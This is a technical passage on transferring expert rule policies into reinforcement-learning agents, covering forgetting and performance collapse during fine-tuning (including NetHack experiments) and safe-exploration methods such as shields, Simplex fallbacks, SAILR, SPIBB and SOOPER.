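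Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus (2022), in *Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, found that critic warm-up is not enough to prevent the fall in performance for a widely used family of learners. During critic warm-up, the actor follows its policy unchanged while the critic learns. They trained simulated walking and running robots with TD3, a standard method for continuous movements, and stopped while the policies still had room to improve. They copied only the policy from each run into a new agent, ran it unchanged for 50,000 steps to train a new critic, and then let the policy learn. In most runs, performance fell steeply as soon as the policy updates began. The agents took about 500,000 steps to recover, while TD3 needed about a million to learn from scratch.

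The new critic had been trained almost entirely on the policy's own actions, yet a neural network outputs a value for every action, including those it has no data on. Wexler and colleagues compared the critic's value for the policy's own action with its values for randomly altered versions of that action. On average, the policy's action ranked at the 52nd percentile, so the critic rated nearly half of the alternatives higher. Under the original critic, which had also been trained on many bad actions, it ranked at the 95th. TD3 moves the actor towards whatever the critic rates more highly, so the actor drifted towards untried actions. In the grid task, recordings of the rules only show the agent toggling the locked door, so a critic trained on them may rate dropping the key there just as highly.

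Recovery is slow because the first bad updates take the agent into unfamiliar states, where the critic's estimates are no better than its random starting values. Better policies can also lose more performance. In one environment, the critic's gradient was about twice as steep for a policy that scored 10,000 as for one that scored 4,000, which made the updates larger.

Wexler and colleagues did not see this kind of drop with PPO and two related methods. This is probably because PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions it has taken, so an inflated value for an untried action does not directly affect the policy. All their starting policies came from earlier reinforcement learning, not from rules. The problem could well be worse with rules, because a deterministic rule policy supplies only one action per state.

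### Exploration noise and forgetting

Exploration noise is usually the least serious cause. Suppose the grid agent succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts and faces lava at ten steps on its route. If it picks one of its six actions at random 10 per cent of the time, it has a one-in-sixty chance of dying at each of these steps, and about 85 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded still do. Measured success falls to about 59 per cent, although the policy has not changed. With exploration switched off, success would return to 70 per cent. An entropy bonus, which rewards a learner for keeping its actions varied, can do more lasting harm because it makes the policy itself more random.

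An agent forgets when training on some situations makes it worse at others. This happens because the same weights determine its behaviour in all of them. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) illustrates forgetting with a tiny game in which the agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. The agent's only input, x, is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. It steps right with probability σ(wx + b), where w and b are learned.

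Suppose the agent starts with w and b at zero and first learns only the way home, until it steps right just 5 per cent of the time there. If c = 0.1, the two inputs are so similar that this training mostly changes b, so the agent also steps right only 5 per cent of the time on the way out. It then practises the way out until it steps right 95 per cent of the time. This again mostly changes b, so the agent also steps right about 94 per cent of the time on the way home. With c = 1, the same training would leave the way home at 5 per cent, because the changes to w and b would cancel out for that input.

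In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small and when the apple was further away. An agent that rarely reaches the apple gets little practice at walking home, so it has few chances to relearn the skill.

They generalise this by dividing a task's states into "close" ones, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" ones, which it reaches only by getting through the close ones. In the grid task, the first room is close and the second is far. Forgetting can then arise in two ways. With a "state coverage gap", the agent starts out competent in far states but not in close ones, and loses that competence while it learns to handle the close ones. With an "imperfect cloning gap", the agent is a slightly flawed copy of a good policy. It copes reasonably well everywhere, but its small errors add up and keep it from reaching the far states, so it trains mostly on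 close ones.

### Hand-written bots and networks in NetHack

The best-known example of an imperfect cloning gap comes from the dungeon game NetHack. The player must descend through dozens of levels, retrieve an amulet and then climb back up. The game generates a new dungeon for every attempt, and death is permanent.

Hand-written bots took the first three places in a 2021 NetHack competition against trained agents (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). The winner, AutoAscend, consists of strategies that can interrupt one another. For example, combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat when the character needs it. The food strategy has three rules: eat safe, fresh corpses until full; if there are none, eat carried rations when hungry; and as a last resort, pray when fainting, but not within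 500 turns of the last prayer.

AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category, which was itself largely hand-written and used a trained network only for fighting. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) reports that AutoAscend's mean score was close to five times as high as that entry's, and places the bot just within the top 15 per cent of human players. It was still far from winning, as the average winning game scores about seven million. Hambro and colleagues noted that strategies were easy to write as code, but that it was unclear how best to give such knowledge to a learning agent.

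Wołczyk and colleagues started with a clone of the NetHack bot AutoAscend, a network that another group had trained to imitate the bot on 115 billion recorded transitions. The clone scored about 5,200 on average as a Human Monk, one of the easier characters, but it rarely left the first dungeon level. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend stays there until it reaches experience level 8, then descends rapidly. Small errors may have killed the clone before it was ready to descend, in which case it would seldom have used what it had learned about deeper levels.

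Wołczyk and colleagues then trained the copy further with a parallel version of PPO, either alone or with one of three penalties for departing from the original network.

| Training | Mean score | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of AutoAscend, no further training | 5,218 | not given |
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning, penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | 1.41 |
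| Fine-tuning, KL penalty on recorded states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty on visited states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Ordinary fine-tuning cut the copy's score by almost nine tenths, to slightly below that of an agent that had never seen AutoAscend play. Fine-tuning with the best penalty doubled the copy's score. Scores in individual games still varied widely, from about 1,000 to 50,000 points.

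Wołczyk and colleagues found direct evidence of forgetting. They had AutoAscend play until it reached level 4, saved 200 such games and let the agents take over from there. Performance from these saved games fell rapidly under ordinary fine-tuning, while both KL penalties consistently improved it. An untrained critic is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the team had trained the critic's output layer for 500 million steps, with the rest of the network frozen, before fine-tuning began. Inflated values are also an unlikely cause, because Wexler and colleagues saw no comparable drop with PPO.

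The runs with penalties also differed from the ordinary run in having no entropy bonus. The bonus pushes a policy towards randomness, so it could have caused part of the ordinary agent's decline. A run with neither the bonus nor a penalty would have separated the effect of the bonus from that of the penalties.

Comparing AutoAscend's 5,300 with the fine-tuned network's 10,588 does not show whether the network outperformed the bot it came from. The bot's score is a median across all starting characters, while the network's is a mean for a single easy one. Means in NetHack tend to be well above medians because a few games have extremely high scores.

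### Two penalties for two kinds of forgetting

The two KL penalties use the same formula but apply it to different states. Let π* be the original policy and π the learner's current one. In a given state, the penalty is

D(π*, π) = Σ π*(a) × ln[π*(a) / π(a)]

The first method, replay by behaviour cloning, averages D over recorded states from before fine-tuning:

L_BC = average of D over states s in the recordings

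The second, called kickstarting, averages it over the states the learner is currently visiting:

L_KS = average of D over states s visited by π

Training then minimises the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus a multiple of L_BC or L_KS. D stays finite if the rules always choose a single action, unlike Zhang and colleagues' penalty for their highway driver, which had the two policies the other way round. In that case, D is −ln of the probability that the learner gives to that action, so it is 0.11 when the probability is 90 per cent and 3.0 when it is 5 per cent.

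Kickstarting worked best in NetHack because the copy was already decent on the first level. The penalty kept the learner competent there while it improved, so it survived long enough to reach deeper levels, where the penalty protected its other skills. Wołczyk and colleagues also multiplied the penalty's weight by 0.99998 at each training step, which halves it about every 35,000 steps, so the penalty gradually constrains the learner less.

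Kickstarting failed completely in the two tasks with a state coverage gap. One was the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the experimenters had pretrained the network only from the seventh room onwards. The network had no useful knowledge of the first six rooms, so kickstarting's penalty for departing from its pretrained behaviour made it preserve meaningless actions there. Replay used recordings only from the later rooms, so it left the agent free to learn the early ones.

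Without replay, the success rate in the seventh room fell while the agent practised the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached the room again, but never returned to its original level. With replay, the success rate stayed roughly stable.

The other task required a simulated robot arm to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning was no better than starting from scratch, but with replay the arm completed all four stages in 80 per cent of attempts. On the wall task, the success rate had dropped to zero by 100,000 steps, although the network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions. Partial forgetting is enough to cause failure in a task that requires a long series of correct moves.

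Replay also has an advantage over kickstarting within NetHack. Some levels contain Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that AutoAscend can solve. Solving it brings no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. A learner that starts on the first level does not reach Sokoban early in training, so kickstarting cannot protect the skill, whereas replaying recordings of AutoAscend keeps training the learner on it. In full games, though, even the best agents almost never got far enough for this to matter.

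The third penalty in the table, elastic weight consolidation, adds up the squared changes in the network's weights, counting changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to the original policy. It needs no recordings and little computation, but it did worse than replay in all three environments.

Retention can also preserve mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that it can be harmful if the original policy is poor, because the penalty then stops the learner from improving. They add that it can be hard to identify the states where the old behaviour is worth keeping. Expert rules may make this easier, since their author often knows which rules are reliable. For the grid task, a designer could apply the penalty only while the door is locked, leaving the agent free to discover that it must drop the key later.

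### Where the NetHack record stands

NetHack no longer has a single record, because researchers disagree about what to measure. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) notes that an agent can earn unlimited points by killing weak monsters on the early levels without getting closer to winning, and recommends counting newly seen map tiles instead. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a study of language-model agents, mainly uses a progress measure derived from human games.

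*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) reported a new record on the standard score task after 30 billion steps, about two weeks of training. Its agent switches between learned behaviours, such as gaining points and recovering health, and receives additional rewards from a language model. In April 2026, *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) reported the best results on the map measure, after 40 billion steps. Its agent was the only one compared that regularly explored both of the dungeon's early branches. Neither team started from AutoAscend's rules, but the designers supplied some knowledge about the game by choosing which behaviours to reward.

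*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* concludes that no approach, including hand-written bots, has made significant progress towards completing NetHack. Matthews and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only humans have won the game. That may be true of the current version, but *LuckyMera* (2023) reports that a rule-based bot called BotHack won an older version, mostly through an exploit that no longer works.

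### Rules written by a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) studies the transition in the grid task *Unlock Pickup*. Kadkol and Wong had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 write rule policies in RLang, a small language for describing task knowledge to learning agents. When a policy failed or behaved oddly, they described the fault and asked the model to correct it. The policy for an empty room needed no corrections, while the one for *Blocked Unlock Pickup* needed about six.

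When its rules used only its seven-by-seven patch, the agent sometimes walked in circles or alternated between a few actions, and it was hard to tell which rule was at fault. The experimenters therefore ran a controlled test by deliberately damaging an optimal set of rules that used the full map. They divided the task into eight sub-skills and replaced one or two of the following five with random actions: finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, toggling it and finding the box.

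How far the return fell depended on which part of the rules was replaced with random actions. Rules that acted at random in front of the door still earned an average return of about 0.88, because an agent doing this soon toggles the door by accident. Replacing the walk to the door lowered the return to about 0.56, and replacing the search for the box lowered it to about 0.2.

Kadkol and Wong compared two ways of giving these rules to a DQN agent, with five random seeds for each. In the first, they trained the Q-network on recordings of the rules' successful attempts before it interacted with the environment. This is value learning, not behaviour cloning, but the resulting network tends to prefer the recorded actions, so in effect it copies the rules. At the start of online training, the agent took its own preferred action half the time, the rules' action a quarter of the time and a random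 action otherwise. The shares of random and rule-based actions then shrank.

Most copying agents started with high returns, which fell to near zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. By 2 million steps, the returns of agents with one damaged sub-skill had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7. For much of the run, these agents did worse than the damaged rules would have done without learning. Kadkol and Wong attribute the collapse to online updates that overwrote the imitated behaviour before the agent had learned to make up for the missing sub-skill.

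Some details of the set-up may have made the fall in performance worse. The rules' share of the actions shrank from 25 to 2.5 per cent over the first fifth of training (400,000 of 2 million steps), so the agent lost most of its help just before the trough. The replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN learns, held 100,000 transitions. Unless something protected the recordings, new experience would have displaced them well before the collapse.

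The rules also used the full map, which the agent could not see. In another experiment on the same task, Kadkol and Wong applied the copying method to hand-written rules that used only the agent's patch. With the two better sets of rules, the agents started at about 0.3 to 0.4 and improved throughout. Copying may therefore be most fragile when the rules depend on information the learner lacks.

### Value warm start

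The second method, value warm start, passes on the rules' knowledge of which states are promising, but not their choice of actions. It works as follows:

1. Run the rules for 200 attempts and keep all of them, including failures.
2. Clone the rules into a network that sees only the agent's patch.
3. Run this clone for 200 more attempts and record the discounted reward that followed each observation o.
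4. Train a critic V(o) to predict these rewards.
5. Copy the critic into the Q-network so that Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

Suppose V is 0.60 in front of the locked door and 0.80 once it is open. At first, the agent rates every action at the door at 0.60. If it toggles the door, the learning target for that action is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79, so the action's estimate rises after a single try. If it drops the key, it reaches a state with a lower V, so the estimate for dropping the key falls. If the estimates were stored in a table, starting them at V would be equivalent to shaping with V as the potential, by Wiewiora's result.

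These agents started with returns near zero because they had no preference among actions, but their performance did not collapse. On most variants with one damaged sub-skill, they reached a return of about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps. The variant without a working search for the box improved much more slowly and caught up only near the end. With two damaged sub-skills, most agents reached high returns after 1 to 1.5 million steps, but the one that lacked both the walk to the door and the search for the box levelled off at about 0.6. An unaided DQN agent stayed near zero throughout.

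Value warm start avoids the early drop partly because it gives up the high starting performance. When only the door-toggling rule was damaged, the rules already earned 0.88 without any training, so half a million steps of learning gained almost nothing. The method is more useful when the rules have a serious gap, or when poor performance during training does no real harm, as in a simulator. A robot that has to work from its first day would do better to keep following the rules.

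The experiment also does not show that removing the preference for the rules' actions prevented the collapse. Unlike copying, value warm start learns from failed attempts and trains on complete returns, which carry the final reward back to every step at once. A fairer test would give the copying method the same data and the same kind of training target.

### Comparing the remedies

Critic warm-up takes few resources and is sensible whenever the starting policy has no critic, which is always true of rules. It corrects random errors, but the performance of the robots and the NetHack agent collapsed despite it. Wexler and colleagues found that loading the original critic or the old replay buffer reduced the drop, but a policy written by hand has neither.

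A trained critic's value estimates can also be too high or too low overall. Methods that learn from recorded data often lower their estimates for unrecorded actions to counter overestimation. If they lower the estimates too far, say to 0.1 when the recorded policy earns 0.7, a new action that earns 0.3 will look like an improvement, and the agent may abandon better behaviour. Calibrated Q-learning, which Nakamoto and colleagues developed from an earlier conservative method, keeps its estimates from falling below the value of a reference policy. When an agent starts from rules, the recorded returns of the rule policy could serve as the reference.

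Other methods release the agent gradually. Kadkol and Wong reduced the rules' share of the actions on a fixed schedule, while jump-start reinforcement learning ties the handover to performance. Wexler and colleagues instead use the critic's confidence. Their method mixes two objectives:

α × (follow the critic) + (1 − α) × (stay close to the original policy)

The weight α depends on how highly the critic ranks the agent's action among randomly altered ones. At the 50th percentile, the critic does not distinguish this action from the altered ones, and α takes its lowest value, for example 0.01. α then rises on a logarithmic scale to 0.1 at the 75th percentile and 1 at the 100th, where the agent learns without restriction.

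The results for one simulated robot, the "half-cheetah", show what this protection costs. The scores cover a million steps of training.

| Starting policy | Method | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores about 4,000 | Ordinary warm start | −589 | 9,626 | 7,180 |
| Scores about 4,000 | Confidence-based | 2,690 | 8,521 | 6,194 |
| Scores about 10,000 | Ordinary warm start | −1,084 | 11,381 | 8,865 |
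| Scores about 10,000 | Confidence-based | 7,393 | 10,875 | 10,169 |

The constraint greatly reduced the drop in both cases. With the strong starting policy it also raised the average score, but with the mediocre one it lowered both the average and the peak by more than a tenth. Expert rules are often mediocre, so the second result probably applies to them better. Wexler and colleagues also tested a plain cloning penalty, smaller learning rates and other constraints, and found that those that reduced the drop also slowed learning. In the NetHack experiment, by contrast, the cloning term raised the final score, because without it the agent lost the starting behaviour it needed to improve on.

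Most of the evidence comes from policies that an earlier learner produced:

| Remedy | Tests that started from rules | Tests that started from learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Critic warm-up | NetHack, did not prevent the collapse | Simulated robots, did not prevent the drop |
| KL penalty on visited states | NetHack, best result | Failed in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot-arm task |
| KL penalty on recorded states | NetHack, second best | Best in *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot-arm task |
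| Penalty on weight changes | NetHack, some benefit | Some benefit in both tasks |
| Old data protected in the replay buffer | None | Robot-arm task, second best |
| Confidence-based constraint | None | Simulated robots, much smaller drop |
| Value warm start | *Unlock Pickup*, no collapse | None |

In the NetHack tests, the learner started from a network trained to imitate AutoAscend, and the KL penalty on visited states compared the learner with that network, not with AutoAscend itself. With simpler rules, a designer could skip the imitating network and look up the rules' action in every state the learner visits. That would be harder with AutoAscend because its choices depend partly on its own record of earlier levels, monsters and items, so it would have to follow the whole game up to a given state to produce its action there.

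## Safety during learning: starting rules and standing limits

A drop in performance during the transition wastes time in a simulator, but on a real robot it can break the machine or injure someone. Starting from expert rules does not guarantee safe training, because the rules determine only how the agent behaves at the start. Even that initial behaviour may be unsafe, since the rules may be less safe than they seem and the agent may not reproduce them exactly.

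### From safe rules to safe training

People usually call rules safe when someone has run or inspected them and found no accidents, but that check covers only the states the rules themselves lead to. Suppose a rule-based driver never exceeds 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared when an obstacle is 40 metres ahead. At its top speed it needs 40 metres to stop, so it just avoids the obstacle. A learner that has sped up to 30 metres per second needs 90 metres, so it crashes if it follows the same braking rule.

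A network that starts from the rules follows them only approximately. As the cart-pole example showed, a translated network may give the expert's action a probability well below 1, and a cloned network can make mistakes in states missing from the recordings it was trained on.

An agent that starts as a perfect copy of safe rules is guaranteed to be safe only while it follows them, and exploration can override them from the first step. Suppose one of ten available actions is fatal in every state, and the agent picks an action at random 5 per cent of the time. The chance of a fatal choice is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per step, or about five per 1,000 steps, whereas the rules never make one. The agent survives a 300-step attempt only 22 per cent of the time. Cutting random exploration to 0.5 per cent still leaves about 500 fatal choices in a million steps.

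Training can also remove the cautious behaviour that the network learned from the rules. Recordings of safe rules contain no accidents, so the critic may overestimate the value of a fatal action, as critics did for other untried actions in Wexler and colleagues' work. The learner may then have to take the fatal action to correct the error.

A starting rule therefore protects the agent only while its behaviour stays close to the rule. If a separate program enforces the same rule at every step, the protection does not depend on the network's weights. In the example above, a program that recognises and blocks the fatal action in every state reduces fatal choices to zero, however much the agent explores.

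Giving the rules control for part of each attempt is not enough to make learning safe. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' *Climb with SHERPA*, rules written by the language model GPT-4o control a robot arm before or after a randomly chosen point in each attempt, and the learner controls it without restriction for the rest. The lack of limits did no harm because training took place in simulation.

### Action masks and shields

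The simplest standing limit is an action mask, which removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If a network facing lava gives "forward" a probability of 0.4, "left" 0.3, "right" 0.2 and "toggle" 0.1, masking "forward" changes the remaining three to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Masking is enough in the grid task because the agent can always turn away at the last moment. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so a mask that checks only the next step would act too late.

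In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) work out in advance which actions always leave a way to stay safe. Their "shield" requires a safety specification and an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do.

The specification is a safety automaton, a machine that changes state with each observation and action. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, a subset of safe states, an input alphabet and a transition function. No transition leads from an unsafe state to a safe one, so later good behaviour cannot cancel a violation. Because the automaton has states, it can also express rules that depend on the past, such as "once the valve opens, keep it open for three seconds".

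Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while users draw off 0 to 1. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The learner's task is to save energy, but it is not given the relationship between energy use and water level.

To compute the shield, the algorithm combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game with 602 states, in which the environment can produce the worst flows the abstraction permits. It finds every state from which the controller can always avoid a violation, and forbids any action that might lead out of this set. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the maximum inflow add 6 litres. It also opens the valve when the water is low and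 keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can open again. The learner makes all other decisions. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

A designer can place the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions and works like a mask, or after the learner, where it replaces unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works for a policy that no longer learns. The learner can submit a ranking of actions instead of a single choice, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

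In a simulated driving task, the unshielded agent still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the tank, agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and did not change the agent's performance. Computing the shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less.

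The shield's safety guarantee depends on the abstraction being accurate. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102. The published construction also treats the game as won once an observation contradicts the abstraction, so from then on the shield permits every action. A real controller would need some other response, such as an alarm or a shutdown.

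### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture is an older design from control engineering. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the architecture to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

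The fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and it may travel another 10 metres between the monitor's half-second checks, so the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is 50 metres away. It has to switch even earlier if the learner could accelerate between checks.

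*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, stresses that the safe controller does not have to be as capable as the advanced one. An expert rule policy that performs its task badly may therefore still be a good fallback if it reliably brings the system to a safe stop.

The usual design requires a proof in advance that the fallback is safe, and hand-written rules rarely have one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. An expert could therefore use unproven rules as a fallback, provided the checks rest on a correct model of the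 system.

In the traditional design, once the fallback takes over from the learner, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the learner and to retrain it during operation so that it becomes safer. The tests include a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

### When the learner relies on the fallback

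If a shield corrects every dangerous choice, the learner may never learn to avoid such choices itself. Suppose it chooses to step forward into lava and the shield makes it turn left instead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to update the learner. One credits "step forward" with the reward that followed the turn. Stepping into lava can then become part of the learner's best policy, because this choice always has a harmless result. The other penalises the rejected choice, which discourages it but does not guarantee that it disappears. In either case, the shield has to stay on after training. Another drawback of penalties is that, in one grid world, the agents that received them settled on a longer route than the best shielded agent, which ranked three actions and received no penalties.

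Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, aim for a policy that remains safe without the fallback. Their method, SAILR, estimates D(s, a), the discounted probability of disaster if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the fallback. SAILR overrides the learner when

D(s, a) − D(s, fallback) > η

where η is a small tolerance. If the learner's action carries a risk of 0.05 and the fallback's action a risk of 0.02, SAILR intervenes at η = 0.01. If both carry a risk of 0.9, it lets the learner act, since the fallback would be no safer. Small tolerances add up, however. With γ = 0.99, the theory allows a tolerance of 0.001 per step to add as much as 0.1 to the overall risk.

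After an override, the fallback acts in the real environment, but the training data record the attempt as ending there with a reward of −1. The learner therefore has an incentive to avoid overrides. This works reliably only if every state has at least one action that does not trigger an override. Otherwise the agent can reach states where it cannot avoid the penalty, and the rewards it earned on the way may outweigh the −1.

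In an experiment with the half-cheetah, the robot had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a certain height range. In one version, a simple rule predicted the height after the next action and handed control to the fallback if that height was too close to the limit. This prevented every violation during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states without any permitted action. When they used an override rule that planned several steps ahead, the learned policies were consistently safe on their own.

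### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

In some fields, trying out a bad policy is unacceptable. A change in crop management or a medical treatment may take years to show results, so designers often have to learn from existing records. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) developed a method for this, called SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. They mention using it for systems that experts design and a learner then optimises, such as dialogue systems.

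Here, "safe" means only that the new policy performs at least about as well as the old one, called the baseline. If the baseline sometimes causes accidents, or if accidents do not affect the reward, a policy can pass this test and still be dangerous.

SPIBB counts how often the records contain each action in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. The following example uses invented numbers and a threshold of 10.

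| Action | Baseline probability | Records | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle door | 0.5 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Step forward | 0.3 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Drop key | 0.1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

After two lucky records, an ordinary learner would always drop the key. SPIBB leaves the probability of dropping it unchanged until there is more evidence.

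Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid where moves sometimes took the agent in the wrong direction, repeating the test 100,000 times with a new data set each time. Ordinary learning from the records improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy. This sometimes happened even with very large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely. SPIBB's policies performed at least as well as the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent of runs, except with low thresholds on the smallest data sets.

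The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a grid of this size, with γ = 0.95, limiting the possible loss to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would require a threshold of about 33 million records of each action in each state, not counting any estimated improvement, whereas thresholds of 10 or 20 were enough in the experiments.

The baselines in these experiments all chose actions with some randomness, but expert rules usually do not. If the rules always pick the same action in a given state, recordings of them contain no other action there. Every alternative has a count of zero and keeps its probability of zero, so SPIBB returns the rules unchanged. To improve them, a designer needs records from another source, such as operators who sometimes depart from the rules. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on data collected by a random policy. It still did better than its competitors,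 but it was not completely safe with a threshold of 10 or less and at most 20 recorded attempts.

Sometimes the people who produced the records followed unwritten rules. For such cases, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline policy from the data. They prove that the new policy still safely improves on the true baseline, and they find little loss of performance in their experiments.

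### SOOPER

SOOPER, developed at ETH Zurich, combines a trusted fallback with a learned model of the environment. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) call the fallback a "policy prior". They start with a cost budget d, which limits the expected discounted cost of every training episode, including the first.

To predict costs, SOOPER trains several neural networks to forecast what each action will lead to. Where data are scarce, the networks disagree, and the size of the disagreement, σ, serves as a measure of uncertainty. The pessimistic cost estimate is

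Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵗ × [cost + λσ]

for an agent that takes action a now and follows the fallback from then on. The coefficient λ controls how much uncertainty adds to the estimated cost. Before every action, SOOPER computes

Φ = discounted cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a)

where t is the number of steps already taken. If Φ is below d, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps control until the end of the episode.

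Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already used 4. The learner proposes an action with a predicted future cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 4, all discounted. Φ is 11, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback takes over. After the model is trained on more data, the penalty for the same action might fall to 1. Φ would then be 8, and the action would go ahead. In effect, SOOPER checks at every step that the agent could still hand over to the fallback and stay within budget.

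The learner trains inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated episode ends when Φ reaches d, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback would have earned from that point. If the fallback would earn 20 and the learner could safely earn 35, the learner is trained to avoid the handover. SAILR's penalty is −1 however well the fallback would have done. SOOPER also rewards the learner for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The resulting data reduce the uncertainty, so more actions pass the test.

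In tests on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car, a version without early endings continued to incur high costs. With them, costs fell and the fallback took over less often as training went on.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also bound the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, by a term of the order

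Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the average loss per episode. In general Γ grows with N, and the bound guarantees a shrinking average loss only if this growth is slow enough.

The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The fallback meets the budget from the usual starting states, under every version of the environment that the designer initially considers plausible.
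- The model is calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true behaviour of the environment lies within the model's stated margin of error for every state and action.
- The environment's behaviour, the rewards and the costs change smoothly, and the designer knows constants that limit how fast they can change.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution, and the environment's behaviour belongs to a known class of functions whose complexity has a known bound.

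The experiments do not meet all of these conditions. For example, the race car's cost is not smooth, because it jumps from zero to the car's kinetic energy at the edge of an obstacle. Knowing the constants is also a strong requirement for a real machine. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to the experiments, though their results are evidence of how SOOPER works in practice. The budget also limits only the average cost, so a single attempt can exceed it.

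Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and navigation among obstacles. They trained the fallbacks in simulations with somewhat different physics, and SOOPER then continued learning under the true physics. On all five tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout training and matched or outperformed every competing method that also met the budget. It also remained safe when they added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, although they had trained the fallbacks without such errors.

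The team then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which receives 60 commands per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five separate runs with a fallback from a simulator, SOOPER kept the average cost within the budget throughout, and by the end it earned about twice the fallback's reward. It also improved performance within the budget in a second series of runs, which used a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car. This is good evidence that the method works on fast hardware, but a small car in an enclosed arena poses far less danger than a car on a road.

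### A hand-written fallback

The fallbacks in all these main tests came from simulators or recorded data. A designer using hand-written rules would have to show separately that the rules meet the budget under all plausible conditions, for instance by running them in many randomly varied simulations. Wendl and colleagues trained their fallbacks to be cautious in this way. Their theory also assumes that the fallback's actions are slightly random, so rules that always choose the same action in a given situation would need added noise.

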